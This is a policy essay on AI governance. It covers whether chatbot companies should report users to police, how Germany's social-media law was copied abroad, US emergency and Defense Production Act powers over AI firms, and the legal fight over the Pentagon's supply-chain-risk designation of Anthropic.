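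Cloud customers' identity records would be more like Eurodac, since customers would have to supply them to get a service. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain powerful AI models. The providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Sanctions investigators and tax authorities could find these records useful for purposes unrelated to AI.

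Not all of this data can stay on users' devices, because most people use frontier models through a company's servers. Regulators can still adopt part of the Apple and Google approach by asking for summaries instead of raw logs, or by inspecting records at the company without taking them away.

### Should AI companies report dangerous users to police?

Usage logs became a political issue after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, and employees had debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet their threshold for a referral to the police and only banned the account, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*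 (2026).

Federal ministers threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach. Within days, the company said it had changed its rules and would have sent the messages to police under the new ones.

Supporters of a legal duty to report point out that companies already monitor conversations and decide in private whom to report. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, backed a consistent national threshold for reporting. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, proposes requiring providers to report clear threats and having an independent expert body review difficult cases. It concedes that such a law might not have settled the Tumbler Ridge case, where it was not necessarily clear that there was a credible and imminent threat.

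Sean Fraser, the federal justice minister, made a broader argument. He wanted to know which conversations police were "currently blind to" that might help prevent future tragedies, paNOW reported. That argument has no obvious limit, because police can't see most private conversations and some of those would always be informative. It resembles the American government's case for collecting everyone's phone records under section 215.

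Opponents doubt that companies can judge threats well. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* observes that even health professionals struggle to do so, although they know about a patient's history and access to weapons. A company that faced penalties for missing a threat would report too many people. The paper adds that police in Tumbler Ridge already knew of the shooter's mental-health crises and of guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the text of the chats. But this also supports requiring companies to report, since a report might have combined the two sets of information.

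Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, compares chatbot conversations with emails and search queries, which companies do not generally monitor for the police. Geist would require companies to publish their reporting standards and the number of reports they make, and would let the government set uniform rules if those standards proved inadequate. The JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil-liberties group, warns that the proposals could bring private conversations under state surveillance.

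The case for reporting is strongest when a user describes a specific attack and seems able to carry it out. It weakens quickly as the threshold for reporting falls, because more harmless people end up in police files. A duty to report would need rules for handling their records. Some could be modeled on Singapore's law, such as a closed list of crimes for which police may use the data, penalties for other uses and a duty to delete. Without such rules, police could consult a report about an angry but harmless user years later, in a case that had nothing to do with violence.

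Canada has not settled the matter. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. It would also create a regulator, whose investigatory powers the law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls substantial. In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new bill.

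## Online-safety laws copied by illiberal governments

A legislature can limit how its own officials use a safety law, but it cannot control how other governments use its text. The best-studied example is Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which required social networks to remove illegal posts quickly. Politicians in Russia, Turkey and Venezuela cited it when proposing their own laws, and free-speech groups say that Germany accidentally created a template for censorship. Those laws do resemble Germany's, but the resemblance explains less of the censorship than the word "template" suggests.

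### The Network Enforcement Act

The German government first tried to persuade social networks to remove hate speech voluntarily, and turned to legislation when the results disappointed it. The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017) applied to commercial networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" content and usually seven days to remove other unlawful content. The network could take longer than seven days if the decision depended on whether a factual claim was true, or if the network referred the case to a recognised self-regulation body with independent reviewers.

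The act defined unlawful content by listing about 20 existing sections of the Criminal Code and created no new speech offences. The listed offences included incitement to hatred and child pornography, but also insult and the defamation of religions. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, objected that offences such as insult were vague and depended on context that companies could not assess.

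Fines could reach €5 million for an individual and €50 million for a company, and were for failing to run a proper complaints procedure rather than for a single wrong decision. Officials needed a court ruling that particular content was illegal before they could base a fine on its illegality. Networks also had to give users reasons for their decisions and keep removed content for ten weeks as evidence.

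Matthias Kettemann, a German internet-law researcher, had warned against the act and thought it unconstitutional. He nevertheless told the Committee to Protect Journalists, in the interview *Germany revisits influential internet law as amendment raises privacy implications* (2020), that there was no evidence it had been disastrous for free speech. His finding is cautious because the companies' reports did not give researchers the data to measure the act's effects.

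Germany soon extended its own act from removing posts to supplying evidence for prosecutions. In June 2020 parliament voted to make networks send suspected criminal posts to the federal police, along with details such as the user's IP address. The president delayed signing the change over constitutional doubts, and a revised version became law in 2021. EU-wide rules have since replaced most of the act.

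### The Justitia studies

Justitia, a Danish think tank, has tried to trace the German act's influence abroad. In *The Digital Berlin Wall*, Mchangama and Fiss (2019) looked for laws and proposals that made platforms responsible for users' posts in a broadly similar way, and noted whether officials had cited the act. They found such laws or proposals in 13 countries and the European Union. A sequel by Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2020) added 11 more countries, plus Egypt, which the first study had missed.

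| | 2019 study | Added by 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Rated "free" | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rated "partly free" | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Rated "not free" | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Officials cited the German act | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The ratings come from Freedom House, an American group that monitors democracy. Most measure internet freedom, though the second study used older press-freedom ratings for Austria and Mali.

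The total of 25 overstates Germany's influence, because officials cited the German act in only about half of these countries. Justitia counted Nigeria and Cambodia because their drafters had looked at Singapore's law on online falsehoods, which had drawn on Germany's. Cambodia had started work on its law in 2010. For five other countries, including Ethiopia and Pakistan, the second study found similar subject matter and provisions but no direct link.

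The count also includes bills that had not passed, and laws against false news, which the German act did not cover. A Malaysian minister defended Malaysia's law by wrongly calling the German one an "anti-fake news law". The studies also had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether countries that ignored the German example passed fewer such laws.

### What Russia and Turkey changed

Germany adopted its act on 30 June 2017, and members of Russia's ruling party introduced their own bill on 12 July. Their explanatory note cited the German rules, according to Meduza's *Russian lawmakers want to force social networks to delete all 'illegal content'*. Russia did not pass a general law on social networks until December 2020, and by then the text had changed considerably. Turkey moved much faster. The ruling party submitted its bill on 21 July 2020, and a committee approved it unchanged two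 days later (Amnesty International, 2020). Parliament passed it on 29 July.

| | Germany, 2017 | Russia, 2017 bill | Russia, 2020 law | Turkey, 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | 2 million registered users | 2 million registered users | 500,000 daily users | 1 million daily users |
| Content | About 20 listed crimes | "Inaccurate information", defamation and anything else illegal to spread | Includes "blatant disrespect" for the state and calls to join unauthorised protests | Includes violations of "personal rights" and privacy |
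| Time limit | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful, otherwise usually 7 days | 24 hours | Without delay | 48 hours to respond to a complaint or court order |
| Who decides doubtful cases | The network or a self-regulation body, with a court ruling before a fine based on specific content | No procedure given | The state media regulator | Courts, and the telecommunications authority |
| Heaviest penalty | €50 million | 50 million roubles (about $830,000) | 20 percent of yearly revenue for repeat offences | Loss of up to 90 percent of bandwidth |

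Russia's 2017 bill kept the German threshold, complaint form and 24-hour limit, but left out the seven days for difficult cases. It also replaced the list of crimes with a category that could cover almost any disputed statement. A network that received a complaint about an "inaccurate" post would have had a day to decide whether the post was true.

The law that Russia eventually passed is less like the German one. *Regulation of social media in Russia* (Richter, 2021) examines it clause by clause. Networks must search for banned content themselves, whereas the German act only required them to respond to complaints. If a network cannot tell whether a post is illegal, it must refer the post within 24 hours to Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator, and restrict access while it waits. Users can appeal a removal to the network and then to Roskomnadzor. The regulator therefore has the role that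 German law gave to independent reviewers and a court.

Turkey's law does involve courts, so the omission is harder to see in its text. Judges can order removals and bandwidth cuts, but their involvement protects speakers only if they are free to refuse a request. Kettemann saw very few legal protections in a system where the telecommunications authority could order removals and companies had to obey. The law also covers news sites, which the German act excluded, and requires social networks to store Turkish users' data in Turkey.

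### How the two governments used their laws

Russia's law took effect in February 2021. From March to May, Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter's traffic because the company had not removed banned posts. Twitter then deleted all but 563 of about 5,900 posts. Roskomnadzor said the posts concerned child pornography, drugs and suicide, or called for minors to attend unauthorised mass events. The last category could include an ordinary invitation to an opposition rally. By June, Facebook and Instagram had been fined a total of 43 million roubles for leaving up prohibited material, and Twitter 27.9 million. Russia blocked all three in March 2022, after it invaded Ukraine.

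Turkey used its penalties to make foreign companies establish a legal presence in the country. It fined social networks that did not appoint a local representative, and in January 2021 it banned advertising on Twitter. Facebook agreed to appoint a representative that month and Twitter followed in March, before the authorities had cut either company's bandwidth.

The ruling party later studied Germany's approach again for another law. Daily Sabah's *Turkey reviews Germany's model for social media regulation* reports that one of the party's deputies insisted regulation did not mean censorship. In October 2022 parliament made spreading false information a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, an offence the German act did not contain.

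### Would they have censored anyway?

Russia and Turkey were both censoring the internet long before 2017. Russia set up a national blacklist of websites in 2012, and a 2013 law let prosecutors order websites blocked without going to court. Turkey sent Twitter more than 6,000 removal requests in the first half of 2019, more than any other country. Mchangama and Fiss acknowledge that several governments on their list might have tightened their laws without the German act. The act could still have helped them by giving them better means of censorship or by making censorship easier to defend.

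Turkey is better evidence that a foreign law can supply the means of enforcement. Çetinkaya and Güngördü (2021) explain in *Human rights responsibilities of social media platforms under Turkey's new internet law* that before 2020, social media companies faced no legal consequences for ignoring official requests because they had no legal presence in the country. The German act required networks to name a local contact who could accept legal papers and answer police requests, so Turkey could present its own requirement as normal European practice. But in Germany, a company that failed to name a contact could be fined up to €5 million. Turkey added the threat of losing nearly all access to Turkish users, which probably did more to persuade the companies.

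Russia took very little from the German act. The 2017 bill that copied it most closely did not become law in its original form. Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter with equipment it had acquired for a separate project to control the Russian part of the internet, and many of the content bans behind the fines also originated in Russia.

Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law suggests that a government can adopt similar rules without drawing on Germany's. It also has a 24-hour removal deadline, but Justitia found no reference to Germany in the proposals or debates. A Vietnamese official later announced that the figure for takedown requests in some areas had risen from 20–30 percent to 80–90 percent, apparently meaning the share that companies obeyed.

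The argument that Germany gave other governments a way to justify their laws is more plausible, though harder to test. When critics attacked Russia's 2019 laws on false news and disrespect for the state, the Kremlin replied that European countries also regulated these harshly. A Turkish government spokesperson said of the 2020 law, "we looked at Germany as our starting point". Kettemann calls this use of the German act a "fig leaf", because governments took the template without its legal protections.

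Such statements show that officials found the comparison useful, but not that it changed any outcome. Neither Justitia study documents a case in which legislators, judges or foreign governments dropped their opposition because Germany had a similar law. EFF (2020) argues that the act gives these governments legitimacy to go further, while accepting that they were hostile to free speech long before it. That seems right, but nobody has shown how much the added legitimacy helps a government that already controls its parliament and courts.

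France's experience suggests that domestic institutions are the larger factor. Its parliament also followed Germany in passing a law with a 24-hour deadline. In June 2020 the Constitutional Council struck down the main provisions, partly because no judge was involved and the short deadline would encourage companies to remove lawful posts. Malaysia's parliament repealed its false-news law after a change of government. Russian and Turkish users had no comparable protection against an equally strict deadline.

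### The German defence

German lawmakers, including some who care about human rights, say they cannot be responsible for what other states do, according to CPJ. In a parliamentary answer published by the Bundestag, the German government said it did not record social-media laws systematically enough to show a worldwide trend.

Much of this defence is sound. The German act had safeguards that the harshest copies removed, and Mchangama and Alkiviadou themselves say it would be misleading to blame Germany for draconian laws elsewhere. If democracies avoided every law that an autocrat might cite, they could hardly regulate anything. Russian officials could also have cited France or Britain.

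The defence is weaker on whether Germany could have foreseen the copying. Kettemann and other specialists had warned beforehand that some states treat German laws as examples, and the Russian bill appeared within two weeks of the act's passage. Germany could have reduced the risk by leaving out offences like insult, which officials elsewhere can easily use against critics. Kettemann advises legislators to limit removal duties to specific serious crimes and to guarantee access to the courts. A government determined to censor would ignore both limits, but it would then find it harder to claim that it was only copying Germany.

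### Britain's Online Safety Act and the new AI laws

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 grew out of a 2019 policy paper that cited the German act, and Justitia counted that paper among the 13 cases in its first study. The British law could in turn become a model, but there is little evidence that illiberal governments have copied it. Sri Lanka passed an Online Safety Act three months after Britain did, with prison terms for certain false statements. The shared name is weak evidence of copying, and critics compared the Sri Lankan act mainly to Singapore's falsehoods law.

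The European Union's AI Act has influenced laws in countries with weak protection for speech. Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since January 2026, and Vietnam's, in force since March 2026, both sort AI systems by risk and prohibit some uses, as the European act does. There is no good evidence so far that either government has used its AI law against critics, but both laws are less than a year old, so this is weak evidence of how officials will use them later.

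The AI Act is also a less convenient model for a censor than the Network Enforcement Act was. It mainly regulates how companies build and deploy AI systems, and doesn't give officials a procedure for removing individual posts. China's rules on generative AI are a much closer model for controlling chatbot output.

A law that copies the European structure could still be misused where it adds local wording. Vietnam's AI law prohibits using AI to create or spread fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order. This would cover a fabricated video meant to start a riot, but officials could also apply it to satire. Vietnam's cybersecurity law already bans "propaganda against Vietnam" and insults to its leaders, so the government hardly needs an AI law to punish critics. The AI law would matter more if officials used it against developers, for example by treating a model's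 answers about the government as a safety risk and ordering the company to change them.

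## Emergency and wartime production laws as a basis for AI oversight

No federal statute covers frontier models, so US presidents who wanted to supervise or direct AI companies have used laws that Congress wrote for wars and foreign crises. The main ones are the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) and the Defense Production Act of 1950. A president can use the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency, though commentators often call all three laws emergency powers. Much of the dispute over the first federal AI reporting duty was about using the Act without a declared emergency.

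### How the three laws work

The National Emergencies Act sets the procedure a president must follow to use emergency powers in other statutes, but by itself it gives the president no power over companies. The act does not define an emergency. The president alone decides that one exists, declares it, and names the statutes the administration will use. An emergency ends if the president terminates it or does not renew it by its anniversary, or if Congress passes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Presidents renew most emergencies every year. About 50 are in force, and the oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter declared it during the Iran hostage crisis.

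An emergency declaration lets the president use several statutes, including IEEPA. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and may demand records of those transactions. Most American sanctions are based on this law. The powers normally end with the emergency. Because the act requires a foreign interest, it gives the president more control over an AI company's foreign customers than over its domestic business.

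Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. The president can use it after deciding that doing so would promote the national defence. Its best-known power is the priority order, which makes a company fill a government contract before its other orders. The same section lets the president allocate goods and services among users and compel companies to accept contracts. Another part authorises subsidies, loans and purchases to expand production.

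Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand from any person any information "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the act. Refusing is a crime. The maximum fine is only $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but a court can also impose up to a year in prison.

Most of the act has always had a sunset clause. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. But in 1953 it let four of the seven original titles expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set wages and prices, as Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes.

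### Executive Order 14110 and the missing emergency

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California later adopted the same figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report on their training runs, on who held the model weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

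The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, objected in *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) that AI "is a reality, not an emergency". The group argued that the act was meant for war or national emergency and that emergency powers should be temporary. It also complained that the order seemed to reach developers without government contracts.

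The text of the act does not support the first part of this objection. Section 705 applies to "any person" and does not mention an emergency. Priority orders do not require an emergency either. A bill now before Congress would add that requirement, which would be unnecessary if the law already contained it.

A better objection is that the government may demand information only to carry out the act, which is mainly about what industry can supply. The Biden administration answered that the president may study whether American industry can support the national defence, and that the government cannot rely on AI without knowing whether it is safe and secure. This answer is convincing for reports on computing capacity or protection against theft, but less so for tests of whether a model could help a member of the public build a weapon, because those concern harm from a product rather than its supply.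 However, the act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a court might well have accepted reports on those tests too.

No court had to decide the question. The foundation had sued only for documents about the order, so winning would not have ended the reporting duty. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require companies to report quarterly and disclose training runs planned for the next six months. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

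An election therefore ended this use of the act after less than 15 months, but section 705 remained unchanged, so a later president could restore the duty with another order. The act keeps most information collected under section 705 confidential. This protects companies from publication, but it is less clear that it would stop one agency from passing a safety report to another for a different use.

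### Cloud customers and an emergency about hackers

The same order also relied on IEEPA, through an emergency that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, which had nothing to do with AI. On January 19, 2021, President Trump used that emergency to order rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, because hackers were renting American servers. Biden's order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department combined the two requirements in the January 2024 proposal on customers' identity records.

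The proposal was reasonably linked to the original emergency, because a capable model can help an attacker find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its legal basis was also fairly solid, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to demand records and the rule covered foreign customers. But each step went a little further than the last, and none required a new emergency or a vote in Congress. The emergency was almost nine years old by the time of the proposal. Trump later revoked Biden's order, which removed the instruction on AI training but left Trump's own 2021 order on identity checks in place.

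### Baby formula, heat pumps and a gas pipeline

Presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act for purposes well outside weapons production. In May 2022, Biden invoked it during a baby formula shortage so that manufacturers could get ingredients ahead of other customers. The next month, he invoked it for clean-energy goods such as solar panels and heat pumps. That August, Congress provided $500 million for the Defense Production Act through the Inflation Reduction Act, although some members opposed using the Defense Production Act for clean energy.

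The second Trump administration has used the same powers for fossil fuels. In October 2026 it announced $42 million to help complete the Constitution Pipeline, which would carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. It had earlier set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The money comes from a $1 billion fund that Republicans created in 2025 with energy projects in mind. To comply with budget rules, they wrote no further direction into the law.

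The administration says that gas supply is critical to defence operations and to allies' energy security. The claim is broad, but the act's definition of national defence has long included energy production. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, points out that the act also supports Biden's choice. Two presidents with opposite energy policies could therefore both use it lawfully. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, blames an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" for turning the law into a general tool of economic intervention. Congress did much of the expanding by adding emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003.

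Political favouritism is harder to establish. Roll Call found that, shortly before the midterm elections, officials had announced several projects alongside Republicans in contested races. Representative Mike Lawler, whose New York seat was rated a toss-up, attended the pipeline announcement. But the administration supported fossil fuels everywhere, and it set aside up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California, a strongly Democratic city. The timing suggests officials used the announcements for campaigning, but not that they chose the projects for that reason.

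An act of Congress must authorise support under the main subsidy power if the total for a single industrial shortfall exceeds $50 million. The president can waive this requirement in a national emergency, or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair the national defence. Biden used the waiver in 2023, and Trump used it for a series of energy programmes in April 2026.

### The emergency tariffs

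In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and over "large and persistent" trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump* (2026) recounts that these included a 25 percent duty on most Canadian and Mexican imports. The tariffs later covered almost every trading partner. No president had used the act for tariffs before. The administration argued that the act allows tariffs because it lets the president "regulate" imports, and a tariff is an ordinary way to do that.

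The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three on 20 February 2026. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the majority held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The administration had already collected more than $130 billion in tariffs. Within hours it imposed replacement tariffs under section 122 of a 1974 trade law, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That section is narrower, capping tariffs at 15 percent and limiting them to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

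The Court considered only what the president could do once an emergency existed, not whether decades-old trade deficits qualified as one. If courts treat AI the same way, a president who declared an emergency over it would face little scrutiny of the declaration but could still lose over a particular measure. A ban on giving a hostile government access to a model would be close to what IEEPA plainly covers, while a fee on every training run would look much more like a tax.

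### What the threat against Anthropic would have required

Four days after the ruling, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms for military use of its Claude models. The company had refused to drop its limits on their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Biden had relied on the act's power to gather information, but Hegseth would probably have needed the much stronger power to compel contracts. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyses what using that power would have involved.

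An ordinary priority order would not have been enough, because it only puts the government ahead of other customers for an existing product, and the Pentagon wanted different terms. The Pentagon could have argued that Claude without contractual restrictions was the same model with the same weights, and that the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could have replied that its restrictions were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted version. The act does not clearly let the government demand a product that a company does not make. Federal regulations normally let companies refuse such orders, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

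Rozenshtein thinks either side could win this dispute, though the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could have pointed out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could also have objected on free-speech grounds, arguing that training a model involves editorial choices, though courts have not settled that question.

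The tariffs ruling would have helped Anthropic somewhat. Rozenshtein cites it for the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authority from Congress before they accept a claim to vast power. But only three justices relied on that doctrine in that case, and the Defense Production Act is explicitly a law for directing the economy.

Anthropic would probably have had to obey an order under protest while asking a court to suspend it, because disobedience is a crime. The threat could therefore have worked even if the order was unlawful. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of designating the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein found it hard to see how a supplier could be both a security risk and essential to national defence. The government could consistently hold both views if it thinks it depends on a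 supplier that may refuse to cooperate, but that is a reason to find other suppliers as well as to compel this one.

### A renewal that lasts until 11 December

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act in this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Congress has renewed the act only for short periods since it lapsed in October and November 2025. Two extensions kept it in force until 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding law signed on 2 September extended it to 11 December 2026. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) changes nothing in the act except its expiry date.

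The House Financial Services Committee approved a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to none in April 2026, so the threat had not destroyed support for the act there. The bill has not become law.

| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | When the president considers them necessary for national defence | Only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency |
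| Demands for information | No emergency needed | No emergency needed, but no collection of sensitive personal information |
| Maximum fine for refusing to provide information | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Presidential waiver of the $50 million limit | Available | Removed, along with the need for an act of Congress above the limit |
| Expiry of most powers | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

The emergency requirement would make an order like the one Hegseth threatened only somewhat harder to issue, because the president decides when to declare an emergency and could try to connect the order to one of the many already in force. The requirement would not apply to section 705, so it would not affect Biden's reporting duty.

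## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon used two procurement laws that let it exclude a supplier, rather than using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. Congress wrote the two procurement laws to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems, and the courts disagree about whether they cover a company that openly refuses certain uses of its product.

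### Two laws about sabotage

The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010. Congress worried that the global technology industry had exposed the Defense Department to attack through the equipment it bought, for example if a supplier hid malicious code in a component. Two years later, the department's instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). The newer law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

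Under either law, the official in charge must state in writing that national security requires excluding the supplier to lower supply-chain risk, and that no milder step is reasonably available.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | Heads of federal agencies |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | The same, except "manipulate" replaces "subvert", and also extract data |
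| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute before the decision | Before the decision, unless there is an urgent security interest |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |

Besides ending a company's own contract, a designation can bar it from the covered work as a subcontractor, so other firms have to remove its products from that work. Under a section 4713 order, a contractor that finds a banned product in its government work must report it within three business days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Neither law covers a contractor's unrelated business, so an aircraft maker could still use Claude for its civilian customers. The Pentagon had never designated an American company before March 2026.

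### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms always barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target by itself.

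In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

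Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act against it unless it accepted the terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and did not call the models insecure. Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

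On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no business working with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

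The Pentagon issued its formal decisions in letters dated 3 March, one under each law. They applied only to Pentagon procurement, so they were narrower than Hegseth's post. Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging the section 4713 decision in the D.C. Circuit, and the section 3252 decision and the two announcements in the Northern District of California.

### The government's argument

The government argues that nobody can fully inspect a large language model, so a supplier could change how a new version behaves without the customer noticing. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile party.

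Michael gave several reasons for distrusting Anthropic. The company wanted limits that went beyond the law, and he considered this an attempt to gain a veto over operations. In a later court declaration, he said the company's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call them in real time to ask for an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Government lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

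Even if Anthropic intended no harm, there is a serious concern. Commanders need to know beforehand whether a tool will do what they ask, and calling a company in the middle of an operation is a poor way to find out. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the point more broadly, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site.

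The government also argued that courts should defer to the department's predictions about security, and that ordinary procurement rules would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. It denied that the case was about speech, noting that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the department acted only after the company refused the contract term. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements, which they said they would not have done if they had wanted to punish him for speaking.

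### The rulings of March and April

On 26 March Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the military obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict". While the case was pending, defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but civilian agencies could keep using it.

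At the 19 May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for its speech. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without that motive. On 27 August Lin ruled that, on the undisputed evidence, Anthropic had met its burden and the government had not.

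The officials supplied much of that evidence themselves. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The two restrictions had been in place for about two years, but no one at the department recorded a supply-chain concern until after the dispute became public.

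Lin also found the government's conduct inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. By threatening to use the Production Act, the government had implied that Anthropic was essential, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model.

The government also failed to support the memorandum's main technical claim, Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The company submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, which Lin noted was a risk with many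 software suppliers.

The procedure was also faulty. Regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. He completed it on the first business day after Hegseth had announced the designation. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but the record didn't discuss any. The government conceded that no statute supported his order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

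The email and the Mythos talks show that officials wanted Anthropic's technology, but governments sometimes buy from suppliers they distrust. The memorandum is stronger evidence, because it treats criticism in the press as a reason to fear sabotage. Making a private negotiation public may well harm trust, but it gives little reason to think a company will secretly corrupt its software.

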